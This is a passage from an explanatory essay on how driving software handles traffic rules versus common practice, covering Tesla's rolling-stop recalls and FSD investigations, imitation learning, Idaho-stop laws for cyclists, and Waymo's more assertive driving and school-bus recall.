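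The counts are not strictly comparable. Liu's intersections had speed limits of 40 mph or more, so Tesla's feature would never have operated there, and the observers did not all treat cross traffic the same way. Still, at most about one driver in four stopped fully in any of the counts. The azbikelaw list includes a 1981 study by Mounce, which found that compliance rises with the amount of conflicting traffic, and Feest's figures are consistent with this. Drivers seem to treat the stop sign as an instruction to check for others and give way.

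New Zealand drivers also copied those who failed to stop. When the car ahead did not stop, 11% of following drivers stopped, compared with the usual 17%. They were no more likely than usual to stop when the car ahead did. Massey University reported that the researcher, Andrew Gilbey, worried that non-compliance would therefore grow over time.

If Gilbey is right, a large fleet of cars that roll through stop signs would encourage other drivers to do the same, but a fleet that always stopped would not lead them to stop. Some of the apparent copying, however, may be consecutive drivers each deciding to roll because they have the same clear view of the intersection.

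### Whether rolling stops cause crashes

NBC Connecticut looked for research on how often crashes happen at stop signs and concluded that hardly anyone had studied it. In the research that does exist, about two-thirds of American crashes at stop signs, excluding four-way stops, involved drivers who said they had stopped first. A relatively small share involved drivers who failed to stop, but those crashes caused more serious injuries.

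Full stops are probably not more dangerous than rolling ones, although these figures would imply that if taken literally, since only a minority of drivers stop fully. Drivers have an obvious motive to say they stopped, and many people think of a slow roll as a stop. Drivers also stop more often when there is traffic to hit. It is safer to conclude that many crashes happen because a driver fails to see or give way to someone, which a full stop does not always prevent. The figures also provide no direct evidence about four-way stops, the only place where Tesla's feature worked.

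Tesla wrote that it knew of no warranty claims, field reports, crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the feature. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because so few cars had the feature before late 2021. Tesla did not report how many rolling stops its cars had made, but if an average of 30,000 cars each made one a day over the three months before the filing, the total would be roughly 2.7 million. When something never happens in n attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. The true rate could therefore be as high as one crash in 900,000 rolling stops. At that rate, the 53,822 recalled cars would have a crash about every 17 days if each made one rolling stop a day.

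The true rate could equally have been close to zero. Nobody had the data to tell, and NHTSA did not publish an estimate.

### What the recall decided

Tesla recalled the feature voluntarily, according to its filing, but Consumer Reports' *Tesla Recalls 'Full Self-Driving' Because Vehicles Can Roll Through Stop Signs* noted that it did so the day after its second meeting with NHTSA. The agency can order a recall if a company refuses, but did not have to here. No court considered the case, and neither Tesla nor the agency cited a study.

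Tesla wrote that entering an all-way stop without stopping completely "may increase the risk of collision". NHTSA wrote in its letter acknowledging the recall, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), that "failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash". NHTSA's wording covers both a driver who runs the sign at 30 mph and a car that creeps past it at 2 mph, although the danger is very different.

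Neither document mentions state traffic law, although the feature's illegality had caused the outcry. The recall therefore did not establish that software is defective whenever it breaks a traffic rule, and it did not settle how dangerous a rolling stop is. Koopman told Streetsblog that NHTSA could find a car's design unsafe because it breaks many state laws, even though the agency cannot enforce those laws.

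Carmakers learned from the recall that NHTSA would treat a deliberate rolling stop as a safety defect, even when the driver had chosen it and nobody was known to have been hurt. The agency has been more lenient with cruise control, which it has long allowed to hold a car above the speed limit. One difference is that a driver using cruise control picks the speed, whereas Tesla's software determined at each intersection whether the car obeyed the sign. The recall did not end the problem. According to Fortune (2023), incomplete stops were again among the faults listed in Tesla's much larger recall of February 2023, which covered 362,758 cars.

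### Idaho stops

Legislatures can also settle a conflict between a rule and common practice by changing the rule, as some have done for cyclists at stop signs. Idaho was the first, in 1982. Carl Bianchi, a cyclist who worked in the state legislature, thought that prosecuting riders for "technical violations" wasted the courts' time, and had the provision added to a revision of the traffic code. Under the law, a cyclist must slow down at a stop sign, stop if safety requires it, and yield to any vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard, but may otherwise ride through.

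For 35 years, Idaho was the only state that let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs. Delaware followed in 2017, and later Arkansas, Oregon, Washington, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Utah, Colorado and Washington, DC. By February 2025, ten states and the capital had such laws, according to the Auto Consumer Alliance's testimony to Maryland's legislature.

Some state laws that let cyclists roll through stop signs set conditions similar to Tesla's. Delaware's applies only on roads with no more than two lanes. Colorado's requires riders to be at least 15 and defines a reasonable speed as under 10 mph, which is higher than Tesla's limit. North Dakota's makes a collision after a rolling stop evidence that the cyclist failed to give way, so a cyclist who misjudges the gap bears the legal risk. Colorado's legislators debated, voted on and published their conditions, while Tesla's became public only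 when the company filed to withdraw the feature.

Cyclists also have a better reason than drivers not to stop. Stopping fully every 300 feet can cut a cyclist's average speed by 40% compared with rolling through at 5 mph, according to research by Fajans and Curry cited in *Evaluate the Safety Effects of Adopting a Stop-as-Yield Law for Cyclists* (Mahdinia, Griswold and colleagues, 2024). The cyclist then has to pedal to regain that speed, while a driver only has to press the accelerator.

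The evidence on safety is mildly favourable at best. Advocates often repeat that cyclist injuries in Idaho fell by 14.5% in the year after the law passed, but Jackson and colleagues, in a review for NHTSA, could not tell how the original study calculated this figure. In Delaware, crashes involving cyclists at stop signs fell by 23% in the 30 months after the law, while other cyclist crashes fell by 8%.

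Jackson and colleagues also compared four areas that adopted such laws with nearby areas whose law did not change, over the two years before and after each change. They estimated how much the law had cut the monthly rate of cyclist crashes:

| Area that changed its law (comparison) | Stop signs, suburban | Stop signs, urban | Traffic lights, suburban | Traffic lights, urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
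| Dover, Delaware (Lancaster) | 5.0% | 0.8%* | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Little Rock, Arkansas (Shreveport) | 1.3%* | 3.6% | no estimate | 3.7% |
| Spokane, Washington (Coeur d'Alene) | 5.6% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| Bend, Oregon (Boise) | 7.9% | 3.7% | no estimate | 5.5% |

\* Not statistically significant.

Jackson and colleagues read these results as support for the laws, but the traffic-light data give reason for doubt. Of the four laws, only Arkansas's lets cyclists ride through red lights, yet crashes at urban traffic lights fell in all four areas, and by more than at urban stop signs. Something other than the new rule was probably reducing crashes, perhaps changes in cycling during the pandemic that the traffic estimates did not fully capture. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish cause.

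Mahdinia and colleagues compared five states that had such laws with neighbouring states that did not and found no significant change in cyclist crashes. Their data covered whole states, including crashes nowhere near a stop sign, so the totals could have hidden a modest effect at intersections. Neither study found that the laws made cycling more dangerous, which opponents had feared. California's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2021 out of concern that children might misjudge the traffic.

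These results do not transfer easily to cars. Many cyclists rolled through stop signs before the laws changed, so legalising the habit may have changed their behaviour very little. A cyclist who misjudges a rolling stop is also the person most likely to get hurt, whereas a car that rolls into someone its software has missed mostly endangers people outside the car.

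## Driving software trained on human drivers, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, a year after the rolling-stop recall, Tesla recalled the 362,758 American cars that had FSD Beta or were waiting to receive it. In the defect report it filed with NHTSA, Tesla wrote that the software could "potentially infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" in four situations:

- driving through some intersections on a "stale" yellow light, one that is close to turning red
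- waiting at some stop signs, where the concern was how long the car appeared to stand still, particularly when nobody else was there
- adjusting its speed where the limit changed, based on the signs it detected and the driver's speed offset, a setting that lets the car exceed the detected limit
- moving out of a turn-only lane to go straight on

Tesla used the word "customs", which is unusual in a safety recall, but did not name any. It also did not say whether the stops were too short or too long, though the remedy suggests they were too short.

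NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla on January 25 and asked for a recall. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on February 7 to recall the cars voluntarily, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

The remedy was another software update, described in Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*. At a yellow light, the software would now take into account how hard the car must brake to stop, how long it needs to enter and leave the intersection, and how far across it would be when the light turned red. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) is 50 metres from the line with two seconds of yellow left. Stopping takes firm braking of 4 m/s², and if the car continues, it enters half a second after the light turns red. At 30 metres, stopping would take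 nearly 7 m/s², close to an emergency stop, but the car would enter on yellow if it continued. Tesla wrote that the change should make the car's decisions "more natural and human-like", which is an odd aim for a recall about breaking traffic law because people also drive through late yellow lights.

Tesla also changed the way the car slowed for stop signs, so that the manoeuvre would feel "more perceptible and natural", and made it signal when it left a turn lane. It removed the option of a fixed speed offset but kept the percentage one. The table shows the difference, using offsets that give the same speed on a fast highway:

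| Speed limit | With a fixed offset of 10 mph | With an offset of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 35 mph | about 29 mph |
| 45 mph | 55 mph | about 52 mph |
| 70 mph | 80 mph | about 80 mph |

A driver who set a fixed offset of 10 mph over the limit for the highway also went 10 mph over on residential streets, where the extra speed nearly doubles the car's kinetic energy. A percentage offset is closer to what police tolerate in Britain, where the margin also grows with the limit. But drivers could still set the car to speed whenever they chose. Tesla added a warning glow behind the speed limit icon that appeared only when the set speed was more than 50% above the detected limit.

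### Version 12

Six months later, Tesla was preparing to replace most of the code the recall had corrected. Elon Musk streamed a test drive of FSD version 12 through Palo Alto, California, in August 2023. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, some of it written specifically for roundabouts, while version 12 had almost none. Musk said no line of code instructed the car to stop at a stop sign, slow for speed bumps or leave room for cyclists. Tesla had instead trained a neural network on video from its customers' cars.

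The car made two mistakes during the drive. It slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted marker without stopping, as most human drivers do, a habit the network seems to have copied from people. It also almost ran a red light, and Musk had to intervene. Few human drivers run red lights, so this looks like a plain error.

### How imitation learning works

In imitation learning, engineers train software to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. The simplest version has five steps:

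1. Cars record what their cameras saw, o, together with what the driver did next, a. The action can be a steering angle and an acceleration, or the path the car took over the next few seconds.
2. The network receives o and calculates a predicted action, π(o). The prediction depends on the network's internal numbers, of which there may be millions or billions.
3. A formula called the loss measures how far the predictions were from what the drivers did.
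4. The training program changes the internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the process over an enormous number of recordings.
5. In a customer's car, the network receives live images and its predicted action becomes the car's action. New images arrive and the network predicts again, many times a second.

A common choice of loss over N recorded moments is the average squared error:

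L = (1/N) Σ (π(oᵢ) − aᵢ)²

This formula has no term for traffic law. A stop sign affects the result only because recorded drivers tend to slow down near one. If they slow to walking pace, a network that stops fully has a higher loss than one that rolls through, so training pushes it towards rolling.

A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of what the recorded drivers did in a given situation. If 9,950 drivers cross a stop line at 4 mph and 50 stop, the network learns to cross at 3.98 mph. Other losses train the network to give a probability for each possible action, in this case 99.5% for rolling and 0.5% for stopping. If the car always takes the most probable action, it never stops. If it chooses at random from these probabilities, it stops about once in 200 times. All three methods reproduce common practice, whether or not it is lawful.

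This is also why the method is attractive. Google's engineers had to notice that their car got stuck at four-way stops and then write code to make it creep forward. A network trained on enough four-way stops would learn to creep without anyone describing it, along with local customs that no engineer had heard of. It can also learn when a practice applies. Drivers in Feest's Berkeley count stopped far more often when there was cross traffic, and a network trained on them would probably do the same.

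### Fifty lawful stops in 10,000

During the test drive, Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software team, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of drivers stop at stop signs. Roadside counts have found that about 14% to 24% do. The definition of a stop may account for much of the difference, because an observer can mistake a very slow roll for a stop, while a car's sensors can show that the wheels never came to rest.

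Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the software to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. At Elluswamy's rate, 10,000 recorded stops include about 50 lawful ones, so engineers who want a lawful car have to change the mix of examples. One way is to give the lawful stops more weight in the loss. If each full stop counts w times as much as a rolling one, full stops make up 50w/(50w + 9,950) of the total:

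| Weight on each full stop | Full stops' share of the training | Speed at the line, with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.98 mph |
| 199 | 50% | 2 mph |
| 3,781 | 95% | 0.2 mph |

When rolling and full stops have equal shares, the network trained on squared error crosses at 2 mph, which none of the drivers did. It still creeps when full stops have a 95% share. Training the network to predict probabilities avoids this averaging, because the car can take the more probable of the two actions. That action becomes a full stop once the weight on full stops exceeds 199, so whether the car rolls or stops depends on a number that an engineer sets during training.

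Engineers can also discard the rolling stops. They would need 2 million recorded stops to collect 10,000 lawful ones, which a large fleet can supply within days. The harder problem is that many of the drivers who stopped fully did so because another car was crossing, and some perhaps because they had seen a police car. A network trained on those examples may learn to stop for crossing cars and police cars but still roll through empty intersections. To avoid this, engineers would have to look for full stops with nobody around, which are the rarest kind.

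Another approach is to have people drive lawfully for the recording. Tesla employs trained operators to collect what it calls "golden manual" data. They had driven nearly 2 million miles in Europe by late 2025, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence supporting its application for European approval. Tesla writes there that its network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Someone has to decide which driving counts as high quality, including whether an otherwise excellent driver who rolls through a stop sign qualifies.

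A company that trains its software on human driving must still choose between formal rules and common practice. Engineers had to deliberately program a car to roll through stop signs, but trained software copies that habit by default, and making it obey the law takes extra work. According to Musk, Tesla did that work for stop signs because regulators demanded it. NHTSA has made no comparable demand about driving a few miles per hour over the speed limit.

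Outsiders also have a harder time checking a company's choice when the driving software is a trained network. When NHTSA examined the rolling-stop feature in 2022, Tesla could list seven conditions under which the car would not stop. A trained network has no such list, but an investigator can drive the car past many stop signs and count how often it fails to stop, or ask how the company selected and weighted its recordings of human drivers.

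### Copying the drivers nearby

Version 12 learns from drivers recorded earlier and elsewhere. Five years before Version 12, Landolfi and Dragan (2018) of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* that a car copy the drivers around it at that moment, but only where they agree with one another. They started from cases in which an automated car lacks knowledge that the people around it have, such as that drivers should pull over for an ambulance.

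Their car plans by choosing the path with the highest score R:

R = Σₜ θ·φ(xᵗ, uᵗ) − β Σᵢ Σⱼ d(μᵢⱼ, ψᵢ) / σ²ᵢⱼ

The first sum, as in ordinary planning, scores the car's positions x and controls u on features φ, such as avoiding other cars and keeping to a lane, with weights θ. The second sum penalizes the car for differing from other drivers. ψᵢ is one aspect of the car's next move, such as its direction or distance. μᵢⱼ is the average of that aspect in a group of other cars, such as those in the same lane, and d measures the difference between the two. β sets the overall strength of the penalty.

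The penalty is divided by the variance σ², which measures how much the other drivers differ from one another. If five nearby cars are doing 74, 75, 75, 75 and 76 mph, the variance is 0.5. If they are doing 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90, the average is still 75 but the variance is 125, so the pull towards 75 is 250 times weaker. The car can also follow the other cars in one respect but not another. When they all drove at the same speed but steered in different directions, it matched their speed and kept its own course.

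Landolfi and Dragan tested this in a simple simulator with four scenarios. In the first, the car swerved around a stalled vehicle it could not detect, because every car ahead had swerved there. An ordinary planner crashed into the stalled vehicle. In the second, the car moved over for an ambulance as the other cars did. In the third, all the other cars were driving slightly above the speed limit, and the car sped up too but never quite matched them, because its ordinary planning still favoured the limit. In the fourth, three cars ahead left the highway and the car followed them, although that was not its route.

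The variance test treats the first three cases alike, but they differ in what the car can learn from other drivers' agreement. With the stalled vehicle and the ambulance, the car gets a fact or a rule that it was missing. When everyone speeds, the car already has the speed limit and learns only that people are breaking it. An engineer could keep most of the safety benefit by letting the car follow others around obstacles but not above the limit.

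In each of two surveys, about 12 people watched animated videos of the cohesive car and the ordinary one and rated both cars. In the first survey most people preferred the cohesive car, and many mentioned that it had not crashed, so Landolfi and Dragan repeated the survey without the stalled vehicle. The gap in safety ratings shrank, but 83% still preferred to ride in the cohesive car and 91% preferred to share the road with it, even though it took the wrong exit. One participant complained that the ordinary car "does not follow the social norms". The surveys are weak evidence of public opinion because they were so small and used animations. The ratings also combine reactions to speeding with reactions to making way for an ambulance, which hardly anyone would object to.

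At an empty four-way stop, a car that copies only the drivers around it has nobody to follow, so it does whatever its ordinary planning prescribes, which could be a full stop. A network trained on recordings of human drivers rolls through because it learned that habit from them. If every car on a road copied the traffic around it and no humans were speeding, the cars would also tend to slow to the limit, because each car's own planning favors it, whereas plain imitation learning has no built-in preference for the limit.

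### Stop signs in six European cities

Tesla published one measurement of how its trained software handles stop signs. Between June and November 2025, its safety drivers made 611 runs over fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. The routes packed in difficult situations, and Tesla had not trained the software on them. It scored each encounter with a feature such as a crosswalk or a traffic light as a separate test, more than 230,000 in all. The results for some of the features were:

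| Situation | Tests | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping out of bus lanes | 1,329 | 1,234 | 92.9% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 2,516 | 92.9% |
| Highway exits | 861 | 810 | 94.1% |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 33,178 | 97.5% |
| Roundabouts | 6,974 | 6,900 | 98.9% |
| Crosswalks | 47,474 | 47,313 | 99.7% |

Stop signs had the second-lowest pass rate of the 24 situations Tesla scored, a tenth of a percentage point above bus lanes. The software failed a test when the safety driver took over because it seemed necessary for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. That happened at 191 stop signs, about one in 14. Tesla counted none of the failures as safety-critical.

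Tesla defines the stop-sign task as making a complete stop and giving way, but the pass rate depends on whether the safety driver stepped in, so a very slow roll that the driver let go may have counted as a pass. Some failures may have had other causes, such as the software missing the sign or misjudging a gap. The low score would fit a network that still tends to roll through stop signs, as the drivers in its recordings did, but Tesla did not publish the reasons for the failures. Even so, the software probably came to a full stop far more often than people do.

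Customers are likely to correct the software less than these safety drivers did. Tesla's testers had instructions to prevent violations, whereas an owner who always rolls through a stop sign has no reason to brake when the car does the same. Supervision is therefore a poor check on copied habits, and works better against behaviour the supervisor considers wrong.

### Driving profiles and speeding tickets

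Tesla still let drivers choose a driving style after it moved to trained software. The rolling-stop feature had come with three profiles, from Chill to Assertive. By October 2025 the profiles ranged from Sloth, which is slower than Chill, through Standard and Hurry to the new Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry.

One way to build such profiles is to label each recording by how fast or how assertively the person drove, and to give the network that label as an extra input during training. In the car, the driver's choice of profile supplies the label, so a cautious profile imitates cautious drivers and the fastest profile imitates the fastest drivers in the recordings. A profile designed to drive faster than most of the traffic is not following common practice, let alone an informal norm. The usual defence of speeding software, that it keeps up with everybody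 else, may cover profiles in the middle of the range, but it does not cover such a profile.

The person in the driver's seat pays the fine when a car speeds with driver assistance on. In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, released a video of an officer stopping a Tesla going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. TechRadar reported the stop in *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*, a title taken from what the driver told the officer. The police replied that "Driver assistance technology does not replace the driver," and NHTSA takes the same position. The warning glow that Tesla added in 2023 would not have appeared, because it needed a speed 50% over the limit and the car was 42% over.

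Tesla decides how each profile drives, but its customers get the tickets and licence points, so the company has less reason to make its software obey the speed limit than if it paid the fines. Drivers do choose the profile, and anyone who picks Mad Max should expect it to speed. This arrangement fails when there is no supervising driver to ticket, as in Tesla's driverless taxis. A petition alleges that these taxis speed in school zones, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026).

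### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into traffic violations by cars running FSD. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. By December it had 62 complaints from the public, up from 44, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

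Most of the reports described cars entering intersections on red or moving into lanes for oncoming traffic. In six crashes, a car with FSD engaged had entered an intersection on red, and four of these crashes caused injuries. Some of the cars had stopped completely, then set off while the light was still red. Other drivers reported that the car crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs. Cars also went straight on from turn-only lanes, a behaviour related to one that Tesla had promised to correct in the 2023 recall.

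Few of these errors look like habits copied from people. Hardly any human driver waits at a red light and then pulls out before it changes, so the recordings contain very few examples to copy. A network may instead rely on the wrong cue. If it learns that a waiting car usually sets off when the cars beside it do, it may set off on red when the neighbouring turn lane gets a green arrow. Imitation also gives it little practice at recovering from mistakes, because recordings of competent drivers seldom show a car getting back from halfway into the wrong lane. A small mistake can then carry the car into a situation unlike anything in its training. NHTSA has not published a cause for the cases it is investigating.

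Running a red light and rolling through a stop sign need different remedies. Drivers agree that a car should stop at a red light, and training on more recordings of ordinary drivers moves the software towards doing so. At stop signs, more recordings strengthen the rolling stop, so correcting it requires someone to decide that the law should prevail. A fleet's errors are also more regular than human drivers' errors because every car runs much the same network. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there.

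In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Tesla with driver assistance engaged ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). The record did not establish whether the driver was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance. Most drivers creep past an empty stop sign at 4 mph, but only about one in 20 passes a sign without stopping or slowing much. A crash like this cannot be attributed to common practice unless the car's speed is known.

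In its December request, NHTSA defined the alleged defect to include responses to signals, signs or lane markings that may break traffic law, as well as inadequate warnings to the driver. The investigation focuses on whether FSD makes some moves too unexpectedly for an attentive driver to prevent them. A rolling stop could fit the definition, but the driver usually has time to brake, and the agency listed neither rolling stops nor speeding among the specific violations.

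The investigation has moved slowly. NHTSA wanted answers from Tesla by January 19, 2026. That month Tesla asked for more time, saying that a keyword search had returned many irrelevant records and that staff still had 8,313 to check by hand, according to NHTSA (2026). A second extension moved the deadline for crash data, including video, to March 9, Electrek (2026) reported. In March the agency gave Tesla until April 13 to describe its own tests of the problem and its software changes, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). By autumn 2026 the agency does not appear to have closed or upgraded the investigation or obtained a recall. It did upgrade a separate investigation, into how FSD copes with poor visibility, after nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

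## Driverless taxis and assertive driving, 2023 to 2026

A Tesla driver can press the accelerator if the software is too timid at a junction. A driverless taxi has nobody to do that, so its software must decide who goes first many times in every city trip. Traffic codes typically require a driver joining or crossing a road to yield to vehicles close enough to be an immediate hazard, without defining how close that is. One car can therefore be much more assertive than another while both obey the law.

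### How long a cautious car waits

Traffic engineers call this decision gap acceptance. A driver waiting to turn into a busy road watches the gaps between passing vehicles and goes when one is long enough. If vehicles pass at random, at an average rate of q per second, and the driver demands a gap of τ seconds, the average wait is:

W = (e^(qτ) − 1)/q − τ

With random arrivals, the chance that a gap lasts at least τ seconds is e^(−qτ), so a driver rejects e^(qτ) − 1 gaps on average before accepting one. The rejected gaps are all shorter than τ, and their average length is 1/q − τ/(e^(qτ) − 1). Multiplying the two averages gives the formula.

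At 1,200 vehicles an hour, a driver who needs 6 seconds turns down about six gaps and waits about 13 seconds. One who needs 9 seconds turns down about 19 and waits about 48, while the queue behind watches every one of those gaps go by. The difference grows quickly with traffic:

| Vehicles per hour | Average wait, 4.5-second gap | Average wait, 6-second gap | Average wait, 9-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
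| 600 | 2 s | 4 s | 12 s |
| 1,200 | 6 s | 13 s | 48 s |
| 1,800 | 12 s | 32 s | 169 s |

A car that accelerates at 1.5 m/s² from a standstill needs about 4.5 seconds to cover 15 metres, roughly enough to clear a junction. A 9-second gap in traffic leaves it 4.5 seconds to spare, and a 6-second gap leaves 1.5. When traffic flows at 1,200 vehicles an hour, accepting 6-second gaps instead of 9-second ones saves 35 seconds of waiting. Accepting 5-second gaps saves only about 5 seconds more and leaves half a second of margin. Engineers can therefore recover most of a very cautious car's lost time without making it reckless.

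Real waits are often shorter because traffic lights bunch vehicles and leave long gaps. The formula also assumes that passing drivers never react to the waiting car, the same assumption that makes cautious planners freeze.

### Inching forward

Drivers on the main road often slow down to let someone in, and a waiting driver can prompt them by inching forward, which signals an intention to go and shortens the manoeuvre. A car that has crept forward 2 metres and is rolling at 1 m/s needs about 3.5 seconds to clear the junction instead of 4.5. It can therefore accept a 5-second gap and keep its 1.5-second margin, which cuts the average wait from 13 seconds to about 8. At that speed it can still stop within a metre, though it may stop in a crosswalk.

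Creeping also helps the software predict whether an approaching driver will yield. Suppose it starts with a 50% estimate that the driver will yield, and that 80% of drivers who mean to yield slow down within a second of seeing the car creep, compared with 10% of the others. The estimate then rises to about 89% if the driver slows and drops to about 18% if the driver keeps going, in which case the car should wait.

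Software has often misjudged these exchanges. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed online videos of Waymo's taxis and of Teslas running FSD. Some cars failed to yield to others, and some failed to go when others yielded to them. Failing to go can be dangerous because a driver who has stopped to let a car through will eventually move if it sits there, perhaps just as the car does. People mostly post unusual moments, so the videos cannot show how common either failure was.

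Newer planners try to predict who will yield and to respect other people's right of way. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that infers what nearby drivers intend from their recent movements. It gives each road user an area of road where they have the right of way, and penalises the car for intruding on it. Earlier researchers had rated drivers as altruistic or selfish. Wang, Yu and colleagues thought this was unfair to someone with an urgent reason to hurry, so they counted intrusions instead. In a driving simulator, their method increased the shortest time gap to other vehicles by 41.8% and average speed by 2.5%. However, simulated drivers don't lose patience or learn to take advantage of a car that always gives way.

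### How Waymo's taxis became more assertive

In 2023 Waymo's cars drove cautiously. Tech Brew's *In San Francisco, robotaxis navigate more than just steep streets* (2023) describes a ride that June in which the taxi made four left turns instead of one right turn. During one of them, it crossed a lane of traffic that had slowed for a pedestrian, and drivers honked because it was still turning when the traffic started again. Before state regulators approved the service, San Francisco's transportation and fire chiefs reported dozens of cases in which stationary robotaxis blocked traffic, according to Fortune (2025). At a four-way stop, a Waymo always let the other car go first if they arrived at the same moment.

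By June 2025 regular observers had noticed Waymo's cars driving more assertively. SFist (2025) recounted that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, took a San Francisco Chronicle reporter on a ride to demonstrate the change. The cars now began rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, which most drivers do even though it is technically against the rules. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, confirmed that engineers had been testing such behaviour to shorten trips. He argued that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do "things that you expect other humans on the road to do".

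Bindley (2025) gave the fullest account that December in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Chris Ludwick, another product director, told her that Waymo had been making its cars "confidently assertive" and could not otherwise have grown in a city as busy as San Francisco, since passive cars disrupt traffic. Ludwick said the software respects the rules of the road but that the rules can conflict. A driver may not cross a double yellow line but also should not obstruct traffic, so a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck now crosses the line, as a person would. Gerdes and Thornton had used the same case in 2016 to argue for treating the line as a soft constraint.

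Some riders liked the result. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them for trips downtown after one sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car. By late 2025 she thought they handled as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed other cars uncomfortably close. Others were less pleased. Marc Schreiber was still in a crosswalk when a waiting Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. A driver followed two Waymos that changed lanes simultaneously in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes.

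Bindley also described a Waymo at a multilane four-way stop that set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Drivers often set off together like this, which gets more cars through the junction. Failing to signal helps nobody, so it looks like a fault or a bad habit the software learned from human drivers. In WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said Waymo told her it had made the cars assertive on purpose but had not set out to bend any rules.

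There is little evidence that Waymos perform rolling stops. One San Francisco resident, Cossette Drossler, told Bindley that a friend had seen a Waymo do it, and Waymo replied that its cars are designed to stop fully. Drossler rolls through stop signs herself and dislikes being stuck behind a Waymo that stops in an empty neighbourhood, but she does not entirely trust the car to judge when rolling is safe. A rider named Avedikian applied a similar double standard in 2024, when a Waymo signalled a left turn and then didn't make it. "It's the kind of thing I do all the time," he said, but he thought a robot should be perfect (Michigan Public, 2024). If many people think this way, they will not give automated cars the tolerance that drivers give one another, even if the cars drive as people do.

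The cars still drive cautiously in some situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos came to a standstill at dark traffic lights. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that a surge of requests had caused delays. In May 2026, readers in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) still described cars that froze at minor obstacles. In New York, Streetsblog NYC's *Tuesday’s Headlines* (2026) followed several Waymo test cars and found that they did not drive recklessly under software control, but drove worse once people took over after the testing permits expired on April 1.

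### Parking tickets and a U-turn

Waymo's most frequent known offence is illegal stopping. Its San Francisco fleet of just over 300 cars received 589 parking tickets totalling $65,065 in 2024, according to city figures that The Washington Post reported in March 2025. Waymo said its cars sometimes stop briefly in a commercial loading zone when the alternatives are a congested main road or a spot far from the passenger's destination. Taxi and delivery drivers do the same and treat the fines as a business cost. The fines give Waymo little reason to change, since each car gets about two tickets a year at an average of $110 each.

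In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, caught a Waymo in a different kind of violation. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol and his partner were looking for impaired drivers when a Waymo made a U-turn in front of them, below a sign forbidding it. They pulled it over, and a Waymo employee apologised over the car's speaker and promised to look into it. California law did not yet let police cite a car with no driver. Many people make illegal U-turns, but they usually check for police first, and nothing suggests that local drivers regard the sign as optional. The software may have missed the sign.

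### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo failing to stop for one. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, passed the arm that extends from the front of the bus while students were getting off nearby, and turned left around the bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17.

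In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo when the company's cars may pass a stopped school bus, and whether Waymo believed its approach complied with "each applicable traffic safety law". The agency had not mentioned state traffic law when it acknowledged Tesla's rolling-stop recall in 2022.

Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles on December 10. In its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traced the problem to a feature that keeps its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. After a software release on August 20 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

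This error came from misapplying two legitimate rules, not from a human custom. In the terms of Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, the software ranked the rule against impeding priority vehicles above the rule to remain stopped, and the new predictions triggered the first rule when it did not apply. The remedy reversed the order. In Ludwick's explanation of the double yellow line, a duty not to obstruct also overrides another rule. That reasoning makes a car useful behind a delivery truck but dangerous behind a school bus. Waymo did not link the fault to its effort to make the cars more assertive.

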